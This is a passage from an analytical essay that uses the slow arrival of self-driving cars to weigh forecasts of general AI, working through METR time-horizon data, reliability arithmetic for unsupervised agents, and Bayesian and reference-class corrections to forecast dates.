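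Marcus later made a narrower prediction in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*. He expected the cars' trouble with edge cases to recur in automated doctors, all-purpose assistants and home robots. This prediction is about whether products will be reliable enough to use, so a proof in mathematics does not refute it.

### Brooks's argument from driving to AGI

Brooks did not forecast a winter in 2019. His argument that AGI must take at least as long as self-driving cars is about the order in which abilities arrive. He told a reader that he was treating the abilities of an AGI as a strict superset of the ability to drive. If *T* stands for the date at which an ability arrives, this amounts to

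*T*(AGI) ≥ *T*(driving)

and Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years puts the right-hand side between 2049 and 2069.

The argument is valid, and it contradicts the boldest forecasts that Brooks was answering. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of respondents expected it within five to ten years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2029. But Brooks also called the experts interviewed in a recent book by Martin Ford wildly optimistic on average, although their average date was 2099. A lower bound of 2069 is consistent with 2099, so this criticism needed a further claim, which he made in passing, that driving is a "very low bound" because it is so much easier than the rest of general intelligence. His own answer in Ford's book was 2200, and he later wished he had said 2300.

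That extra belief now looks doubtful. If driving were so much easier than the rest, we would expect machines to have mastered it well before they could contribute to research mathematics. Brooks could fairly reply that AGI has not arrived, and that a machine that can't drive is not fully general. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't violate his inequality. But the inequality applies only to complete generality, so it doesn't limit how soon AI could write most software or do most science, which are the abilities many people who worry about AGI have in mind.

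If AGI in Brooks's sense arrived in 2035, it would be able to drive in 2035, and Urmson's estimate would be wrong. Anyone who is confident that driving will take until 2049 has therefore already assumed that AGI won't come sooner. Likewise, a good reason to expect AGI early is also a reason to expect driving early. Brooks used the date for driving to estimate the date for AGI. That was sensible in 2019, when Urmson, who had led Google's project, knew much more about cars than anybody knew about AGI. It is less obviously the right approach in 2026.

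One of Brooks's readers suggested that driving on unmodified roads would require an almost complete AGI. Brooks was not sure, but said he might be too optimistic. If the reader was right, self-driving cars would still fail in some rare situations until just before AGI arrived. Unfinished cars would then be normal even a year or two before AGI, so they wouldn't be evidence that AGI was far away.

In December 2023, Yarrow Bouchard asked why, if AGI was imminent, people couldn't hail a robotaxi able to drive wherever and whenever a typical person can. The robotaxis already available in Phoenix couldn't do that. Driving seemed narrow enough to need much less than AGI, so if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035, Bouchard would expect engineers to have solved driving by 2023. They had not, which made AGI by those dates seem less likely.

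This version is harder to dismiss than Brooks's because it works even if AGI doesn't require the ability to drive. It depends on how surprising unsolved driving would be in a world twelve years from AGI. One reply was that twelve years is a very long time in AI. In December 2011, AlexNet did not exist and neural networks were a minor area of research. A new kind of AI could develop from almost nothing in that time, so the state of self-driving in 2023 might be weak evidence about AI in 2035. A more basic objection applies to both this version and Brooks's.

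### Moravec's paradox

Both arguments are strongest if driving is one of the easier things people do. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to doubt this in 1988. He observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is a recent skill that people are not especially good at.

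Christiano applies this to driving and denies that he invented it as an excuse after losing his bets. He says the belief that science is clearly hard and perception probably easy was fairly common in the mid-twentieth century and had gone out of fashion long before 2016.

Yet some experts in 2016 did have a rule that implied driving would be far easier to automate than research mathematics. Marcus quotes Ng's advice that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Driving consists mostly of judgments that take less than a second, while research mathematics can take years. The rule fitted the evidence at the time, because deep learning's first great successes were in recognising images and speech. Marcus rejected the rule as exaggerated, but he too thought deep learning was much better suited to perception than to open-ended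 reasoning.

Piekniewski, on the other hand, accepted Moravec's paradox and even called it the only problem in AI really worth solving. He noted that Uber's software had spent seconds trying to decide what Herzberg was, when it should have avoided her. A human driver reacts to an obstacle first and identifies it afterwards, using a sense of space and motion that was just as useful to animals 100 million years ago. This explains well why driving is hard, but it undermines his forecast, because difficulty with such ancient skills is no reason to expect trouble with language or mathematics, which people acquired very recently.

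AI's abilities arrived in the order Moravec would have predicted, but this is only moderate evidence that he had the right explanation. AI companies had far more useful text than useful driving data, they could run much larger networks in a data centre than in a car, and they could check a proof before anyone relied on it. Any of these could have put mathematics ahead of driving even if evolution had nothing to do with it.

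### Comparing rates of improvement

Driving might have fallen behind because it improved more slowly or because it had further to go. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, tried to compare the rates of improvement. An AI system's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In an earlier study of software tasks, METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

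For cars METR used the distance between disengagements that Tesla owners had reported to a public website. It left out software versions with few miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It then turned distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. Suppose a car averages 40 miles between disengagements, half of them in the city. The first 20 miles take 40 minutes and the other 20 take 20 minutes, so the average time between disengagements, *k*, is an hour. If the car is equally likely to fail at any moment, its chance of lasting *t* minutes is exp(−*t*/*k*). Setting this to one half gives

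time horizon = *k* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69*k*

which is about 42 minutes for this car.

METR found that Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling in 20 months. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the doubling time was between two and six months. With a constant failure rate, doubling the horizon halves the failures. A nine takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, halvings, so at Tesla's rate

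years per nine = 3.32 / 0.6 ≈ 5.5

Karpathy recalls much faster progress, of two or three nines in five years. The table shows both rates on the same scale, along with the California reports on Waymo's test cars.

| Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software and reasoning | 2 to 6 months | 7 to 20 months |
| Karpathy, Tesla over five years | 6 to 9 months | 1.7 to 2.5 years |
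| Waymo's Californian reports, 2016 to 2020 | 19 months | 5.2 years |
| METR, Tesla | 20 months | 5.5 years |

Over five years, failures fall eightfold at METR's rate and between a hundredfold and a thousandfold at Karpathy's. Karpathy's range includes the seven-month doubling time that METR first found for software. If he is right, self-driving improved about as fast during his time at Tesla as software did in the years after 2019, and it was late mainly because it started so many nines short of the reliability it needed.

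Several things could reconcile the two figures. Karpathy was unsure of his number, and he was describing an earlier stage, with more common faults still to fix. METR's data probably come mostly from later versions, when more of the remaining failures were rare. Owners also take over for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as when the car drives too slowly or picks the wrong lane. If those annoyances persist while the dangerous mistakes disappear, disengagements will fall more slowly than the failures Karpathy cared about. Waymo's Californian reports give almost the same rate as the slower figure, which supports it, although those reports have flaws too.

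METR's comparison has other weaknesses. Owners may use the software only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look better than it is. If they try harder roads as it gets better, the figures will also understate its improvement. METR was more concerned about leaving out Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead of Tesla but which did not publish the necessary data.

Driving was also the only field in the study that METR measured in real use. The others were measured with benchmarks, whose tasks are easy to run and score, so companies can readily train AI systems on similar ones. Part of the gap between 20 months and two to six months may therefore come from comparing real work with tests, and progress in software might also look slower if METR could measure it on the job.

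A long drive also may not be a long task. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row are still one-hour tasks, because they split into independent pieces. A four-hour drive splits almost as easily, since a new driver could take over at any petrol station without knowing what had happened before. So the horizon for driving measures only how long a car can drive before it fails, while the horizon for software also reflects how difficult a problem the AI can handle. Doubling the driving horizon may therefore not be the same achievement as doubling the software horizon.

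METR's results on computer use, in which an AI system operates websites and programs as a person would, show that a low level of ability need not mean slow progress. In 2025 the horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. In a sample of failures from one benchmark, more than three quarters involved clicks in the wrong place, often after the AI had planned the right steps. Moravec would have expected roughly this, although misplaced clicks may not explain poor results on a second benchmark, which supplied web pages as text. But computer use was improving about as quickly as software and was only about two years behind it. Difficulty with perception therefore can't fully explain Tesla's slow rate of improvement.

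### Did driving stall?

METR's later measurements cover software but not driving. In August 2025 METR added GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Going from GPT-5's horizon to 16 hours in nine months would be a sevenfold gain, or a doubling about every three months. At 0.6 doublings a year, a Tesla would have improved by 37% in the same time.

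The newer figures for cars are closer to informed guesses. AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?* puts Tesla at no more than 13,000 miles between interventions, and Waymo at probably more than 100,000 if somebody were supervising its cars. If those limits are right, Tesla is at least 0.9 nines behind Waymo. That is about five years of progress at METR's rate, or one and a half to two at Karpathy's.

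The guess about Waymo also allows a rough check over a longer period. Google reported 1,244 miles between disengagements for 2015. Reaching 100,000 miles about ten years later would be an eightyfold improvement, or a doubling roughly every 19 months, and faster if the true figure is higher. The two mileage figures don't measure quite the same thing, so the close agreement with METR's 20 months is partly luck. But even if the eightyfold estimate is several times too high, progress clearly didn't stall over that period.

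The self-driving business stalled for a time. Investors withdrew in 2022, and Waymo's public service stayed in the Phoenix suburbs for most of two years. But the driving software kept improving, though unevenly, and in recent years probably several times more slowly than AI for software and mathematics.

We can be less sure that the improvement was exponential. METR says only that its data are consistent with exponential growth. At 0.6 doublings a year, three years of data contain fewer than two doublings. Over that range an exponential curve looks much like a straight line, especially when the figures are as noisy as the owners' reports. The Californian reports cover a longer period, but their figures fluctuate too much to show whether the growth was exponential.

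At METR's rate, failures fall by about 34% a year. An engineer with a large fleet could measure that easily, but a passenger would probably notice no change, so steady progress could look like a stall.

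## Does the reliability problem carry over to general AI systems?

A driverless car has to be extremely reliable before anyone can use it, so even fast improvement took years to produce one. Andrej Karpathy thinks much professional software work has the same requirement, which would mean a similar wait for AI systems that do that work alone. Paul Christiano thinks driving is unusual in this respect. Dwarkesh Patel raised several further objections when he interviewed Karpathy in October 2025.

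### Karpathy and his critics

Karpathy told Patel that the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where mistakes do the most harm. He made an exception for casual programs that people create by describing them to a chatbot. But he said one mistake in production code, which customers depend on, might leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He thought the harm software could do was almost unbounded, and expected production code to need the same march of nines as a self-driving car.

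Patel mentioned the usual reply that cars took so long because people make so few mistakes at the wheel. He put the human rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and said a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to work that long without a mistake. Seven years is about right for full-time driving, because 400,000 miles at 30 miles an hour takes about 13,300 hours. But Patel also noted that software agents would get through those hours much faster. If a company ran 1,000 agents day and night, each working at a person's pace and making serious mistakes as rarely as a human driver, it would have nearly two serious mistakes a day.

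A company with 1,000 equally careful human engineers would make such a mistake about every two working days. Large software companies survive because they catch most mistakes before release, which is close to Christiano's point about testing and reconsidering. He adds that most minutes of driving are easy, and that the job is largely to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. In many other jobs, exceptional moments matter more for the opportunities they offer.

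In research mathematics, for example, a program that solved 1% of the open problems it attempted would be extremely valuable, whereas nobody would ride in a taxi that finished 99% of its trips safely. If the program's attempts at one problem were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Repeated attempts also let a film crew get one clean drive out of a poor car, but in mathematics the method is legitimate, provided that someone can tell which attempt worked.

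Patel's other objections were about abilities that general AI systems have and early self-driving cars lacked. Engineers spent much of the delay teaching cars to perceive the world and respond sensibly to unfamiliar things, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Today's large models already have much of this ability, so putting one to work in a new profession might be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was unsure how much of the ability came without extra work, since the models still had many gaps. But he also said a special-purpose system might be harder to build because it doesn't emerge from more general training, which seems to support Patel's argument.

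Patel also observed that office work doesn't require a small, fast network, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy largely agreed. He expected a shortage of computing power to limit response times somewhat, but called software "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. Cheap copying should greatly shorten the time from a first working system to widespread use, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the first system, which is the part of the delay that reliability explains best.

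Karpathy still thought the comparison was useful for law, insurance and public opinion. He wondered what the AI equivalent of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be, and whether AI products would also depend on workers customers never see.

### What Karpathy said next

In the same interview, Karpathy said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little guidance, couldn't yet replace an employee or an intern. "They just don't work," he said, and he expected fixing them to take about a decade. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi replied that a decade seemed like an eternity and that 2026 might be the year people began to get a lot of value from agents.

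The blogger was closer on programming. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that Karpathy was still writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and that agents were writing about 80% of it in December. In February he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (Willison, 2026). His example was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. By March, he said, he had not written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026).

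Karpathy changed his mind quickly, but more about how useful agents were than about how reliable they were. He also warned that they made subtle conceptual mistakes, like "sloppy junior developers", and acted on wrong assumptions. He could still use them because he was there to correct them, so agents could transform his work long before they were reliable enough to replace him.

### When is an unreliable system useful?

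A simple model shows why supervision helps so much more in programming than in driving. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours. An agent attempts it and succeeds with probability *p*. The person then spends a fraction *c* of *T* checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent failed. On average this takes

*cT* + (1 − *p*)*T*

hours, which is less than *T* whenever

*p* > *c*

An agent that succeeds half the time therefore saves time if checking takes less than half as long as doing the work. Supervising a car takes the whole trip, so *c* is 1. Driver assistance may make the trip safer or more restful, but even a perfect car saves its driver no time until it no longer needs watching. In most office work, by contrast, an agent can save time even at fairly low reliability.

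*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents that fail at more than half of these tasks could still save a useful amount of time. If checking takes a fifth as long as the work, and a person redoes the failed tasks, a three-hour task would take that person about 2.2 hours on average.

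The model assumes that the check catches every failure. How much it matters if one gets through depends on the job:

| | Driverless taxi | Machine-checked proof | Production code | Agent alone for days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Possibly a death | Wasted computing time | Usually small, occasionally enormous | Depends on what it can access |
| Checking before use | Almost none | A program checks every step | Tests and review catch many errors | Automatic checks only |
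| Can someone undo it? | No | Yes | Usually, but not a data leak | Some actions only |
| Time pressure | Fractions of a second | None | Usually little | Usually little |
| Useful under supervision | Saves no time | Yes | Yes | Yes, but then it isn't alone |

Anthropic's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of a task that avoids the reliability problem. An author who averaged one random mistake per million lines would have a chance of exp(−17), or about one in 24 million, of getting every line right the first time. Claude didn't need to be nearly that reliable, because the Lean proof checker rejects invalid steps and the system can try again. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but the statement is a tiny part of the text. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of Claude's ability but very weak evidence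 that it could be trusted with a task that nothing checks.

Karpathy and Christiano each seem partly right about production code. Companies can test a change, release it to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks, so most mistakes do little harm. But they can't take back a leaked Social Security number, and tests often miss security flaws because people write them for failures they have already thought of. The march of nines probably applies to code where mistakes are hard to detect and impossible to reverse. Even there, the standard is human engineers, who also write code with security flaws.

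### An agent left alone for days

If nobody checks an agent's work as it goes along, small error rates add up. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *s*, and any failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is *s*ⁿ:

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

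Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9% per action, allows a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. An agent that takes one action a minute for three days takes 4,320 actions. To have a 90% chance of making no mistakes, it would have to average no more than about one mistake per 41,000 actions, a standard closer to that of driving than to that of ordinary office work.

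Few real tasks fail at the first mistake, because an agent can often notice it and go back. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, but a test catches 90% of the errors and the agent repeats those steps. Its reliability per step then rises from 99% to about 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%, while it repeats only about one step in a hundred.

Testing and retrying works only if the agent can repeat the step and the test can detect the error. An agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer, for example. And if a second copy of the same model does the checking, it may share the wrong assumption that caused the mistake. This makes Karpathy's complaint about assumptions more worrying than a complaint about typing errors would be.

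People can deal with irreversible actions separately. If one in a hundred of the agent's 4,320 actions could do lasting harm, a person could approve those roughly 43 actions, about 14 a day, and leave the rest to the agent. Waymo's remote assistance is a similar compromise, although the agent can usually wait longer for an answer than a car in traffic can. But the agent, or the software around it, has to recognise which actions are dangerous.

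### Do failures strike at random?

The calculation for *n* steps also assumes that failures are independent. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a similar model roughly fits METR's results on software tasks, first published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In his model an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

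2^(−*t*/*h*)

An AI system's 80% horizon should then be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth. GPT-5's 50% horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes. The actual figure was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

We shouldn't make too much of that difference. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. An 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, so a slight change in the success rate can move it a long way.

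Repeated attempts at the same task are a better test of the model. METR runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of tasks. But on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So most of its failures came from tasks it couldn't do rather than from random slips.

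Retrying helps less when an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 88% of the time. If the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, the figure is 63%. But the same pattern makes the agent more dependable on tasks that suit it. Four attempts in a row would all succeed 35% of the time, compared with 6% if failures were independent. A company that can identify the suitable tasks can give an agent only those, much as Waymo chooses its service areas.

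### How long can tasks be?

METR has since measured much longer horizons than GPT-5's. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long they would take people. METR later tested the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which reached the 16-hour limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

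The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizon estimates too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

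METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects that horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, and with Ord's ratio, tasks that AI now completes half the time would reach 99% reliability in about three and a half years and 99.99% in about seven and a half. At the faster recent doubling time of about four months, they would take about two years and a little over four. On these figures, the march of nines would delay unsupervised AI by years rather than decades. But the calculation covers only well-defined, automatically scored software tasks, and the delay may be much longer for real work.

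Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the reliability problem does carry over. He compares data on work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. By his ratios, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on the company's real research work only for tasks of up to about 12 minutes, and Google's for tasks of up to about 9 minutes. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

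An 80% horizon of 12 minutes seems hard to reconcile with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. With a constant failure rate, 46% success at three hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes. Some real tasks may be impossible for the agent whatever their length, perhaps because the instructions are unclear or the tools it needs are missing. If that were true of one task in six, the 80% horizon would fall to about 12 minutes. I chose that share to fit the figures, so the match doesn't show that this explanation is right. Even so, the example shows that a very short 80% horizon needn't mean that the agent makes mistakes constantly.

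### How consistent are current models?

Even on very easy questions, current models are less consistent than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants. Most people can answer them. One, for example, asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5 to 92.4%.

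Part of this drop comes from compounding, since four independent answers at 97% would all be right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for AI than randomly chosen easy ones, because each family started from a question that at least one model got wrong. This may be why Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found after considerable use that the model's remaining weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors. Someone who asks a few dozen ordinary questions could easily miss a failure rate of 2 or 3%, though it would give a business that asks a million questions tens of thousands of wrong answers.

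Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. That weakens Patel's suggestion that perception no longer takes separate work, at least for jobs that depend on looking closely at things. The best models did get every family right at least once in four tries, so they mostly had the ability but didn't use it consistently. For these questions, asking several times and taking the most common answer should help, though less if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

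The gap is larger on longer office tasks. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong tested six models, including the two newest leading models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A draft that scores 65% may still save an employee hours, but Epoch couldn't publish it unchecked.

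Better models help when people supervise them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was only one task, and speed is easy to measure, so people could quickly tell whether a change had worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour on a larger scale, in which its agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge the results.

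METR also found the models weakest at judging results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

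Such work differs from driving in that a bad test design doesn't kill anyone and its author has plenty of time. But a program can't check the work, which makes it harder to train a model to do it and to use the model's output safely. If checking a research plan takes an expert nearly as long as writing one, *c* is close to 1, and an unreliable agent saves as little time as a self-driving car that someone has to supervise.

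## How far should the case move a forecast of general AI?

Only some jobs for AI require as much reliability as driving does, so the late arrival of self-driving cars can't justify the same correction to every forecast. To quantify the correction, a forecaster can start by asking what the delay is evidence for.

### Two explanations of the delay

Suppose long gaps between a good demonstration and a working product are either general in AI or specific to tasks like driving. Someone who is undecided gives each possibility a 50% chance. The probabilities in this example are illustrations, not estimates.

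If long gaps are general, a long delay for self-driving cars was very likely, say 90%. But it was also fairly likely if they are special to tasks like driving, say 70%, because driving is exactly where that explanation predicts them. Bayes' rule then gives

P(general, given the delay) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

The delay moves the general explanation only from 50% to 56%, because both explanations predicted it. The result depends mostly on the 70%, and people disagree about that number:

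| Chance of the delay if long gaps are special to tasks like driving | Chance that they are general, after the delay |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 30% | 75% |

Brooks called driving a "very low bound" on general intelligence, so he should have found a long delay surprising unless AI was hard in general. That puts him near the bottom of the table. Christiano is near the top because he thinks driving could be as hard to automate as science. The two can therefore agree about everything that happened to the cars and still change their forecasts by very different amounts.

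Evidence from other fields is better for telling the two explanations apart. Coding agents went from barely working to writing most of Karpathy's code in about two months. Suppose such a short gap had a 30% chance if long gaps are general and a 60% chance if they are special to tasks like driving. After the evidence from self-driving cars, the odds on the general explanation were 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.29 to 1. The evidence from coding agents halves those odds to 0.64 to 1, which gives the general explanation a probability of 39%. A second, equally informative short gap would reduce it to 24%.

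Evidence from office work, however, favors the general explanation, since none of the models in Epoch AI's latest test met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If that result was 80% likely under the general explanation and 50% likely under the other, the cars, the coding agents and the office work together put the probability of the general explanation at 51%, almost where it started. We should also be careful about counting successes in coding and mathematics as separate evidence, because they come from the same models and both fields have automatic checks.

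Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance if long gaps are general and a 60% chance if they aren't. If the forecaster starts out thinking the two equally likely, the overall estimate is 45% before considering the cars and 43% afterwards. Even someone in the bottom row of the table would only go down to 37.5%. The cars alone should lower most forecasters' estimates by a few percentage points, and by more only for people who thought driving would be easy.

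### Multiplying the wait

A cruder method is to assume that a new forecast will overrun by the same proportion as an old one. A 2016 forecast for 2020 that came true in 2026 took ten years instead of four, or 2.5 times as long. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) by 2030. That is also about four years away, so the same factor gives 2036.

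The 2.5 comes from choosing ten cities as the finish line, and other choices give very different dates:

| Finish line for the cars | Reached | Multiple of the stated wait | The 2030 forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service open to the public somewhere | 2020 | 1 | 2030 |
| A service open to everyone in a dense big city | 2024 | 2 | 2034 |
| Service in ten cities | 2026 | 2.5 | 2036 |
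| Half of American driving, if Waymo's mileage doubles every year | 2039 | 5.75 | 2049 |

The top two rows are the fairest comparison for the arrival of a first system. They give 2030 to 2034, which does little to refute Patel.

The correction also depends on whether the original forecast was a target or a probability. The carmakers mostly announced targets, which tend to be the earliest dates that look possible. Christiano gave a probability, and the ten cities he forecast took only about 1.4 times as long as he had allowed. Applying that factor would move a forecast of general AI from 2030 to 2031 or 2032. Even this correction may be too large. A good forecaster's median dates should turn out too early about half the time, so one late arrival isn't a reason to push back all the others.

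There is now more direct evidence about AI companies' promises than the record of self-driving cars. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were almost the only people who were too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18. That is 1 to 3 times as long as they predicted, so the factor of 2.5 from self-driving cars is plausible for a chief executive's forecast, though a little high.

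Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's internal goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which was 29 months away, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Applying Todd's range to those 29 months gives a date between March 2028 and early 2033, though a factor that comes from six-month promises may not suit longer ones.

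Another factor comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Dividing 1 by those figures gives a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Todd notes that the scenario was the path its authors considered most likely and that their median dates were later, so a factor somewhat above 1 doesn't mean they were overconfident.

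Multiplying a forecast works worst when the forecaster has already learned from self-driving cars. Karpathy was drawing on five years of slow progress at Tesla when he said in October 2025 that useful agents would take about a decade. Multiplying his decade by 2.5 gives 2050, but this applies the same lesson twice. The most cautious forecasts need this correction least, yet multiplying adds the most years to them.

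The factor also magnifies changes in a forecast. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence in 2034, which the factor turns into about 2046. In November 2026 the group gave roughly even odds to a similar milestone before 2028, which becomes 2029. The group moved its date by about six years, but the stretched date moved by 17.

### Forecasts that came true early

Self-driving cars are a poor reference class by themselves because people remember them for being late. A class made up only of famous disappointments would make technology look as if it always arrives late, so a fair one also has to include AI results that arrived early.

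Go is a well-known example. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat a top professional on equal terms. AlphaGo, a deep learning system from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected such fast progress. In 2021 Christiano had given AI an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025. His Brier score for that forecast is 0.85, more than twice the 0.36 he got for giving the cars 60%. He wrote in 2023 that he had overestimated and underestimated AI about equally often, and this underestimate supports that claim.

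AI researchers made the largest error. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved less than two years after the survey.

| Forecast | Stated wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
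|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, from 2016, counting ten cities | 4 years | 10 years | 2.5 |
| Christiano's bets on ten cities | 7¼ years | Just under 10 years | 1.4 |
| Beating a top Go professional | 10 years | Under 2 years | 0.2 |
| Solving a famous mathematical problem | About 30 years | Under 2 years | Under 0.1 |

It makes no sense to average these ratios, because the cars are in the table for being late and the mathematics for being early, and four other cases would give a different average. The table does show that a factor of 2.5 is far from a law of AI forecasting.

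A better reference class starts from a list drawn up without regard to the results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 are no longer open. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The best single year in that period had four, so extrapolating from even that year would have predicted two in six months. The other 68 problems stay in the count, so the result can't come from looking only at successes.

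The number of failures matters as much here as it did for Tesla's video. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the model had attempted about 4,000, so it made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all attempts. In an earlier announcement the rate had been 45%, presumably on a different set of problems.

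Forecasting panels offer another such list, because they fix their questions in advance. Todd made five formal forecasts for one panel. Three of the outcomes fell within his stated range, but on the other two questions he expected much slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, expected even slower progress than he did. Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a real possibility, so he has a reason to favor this conclusion, but he also publishes the forecasts on which he did badly.

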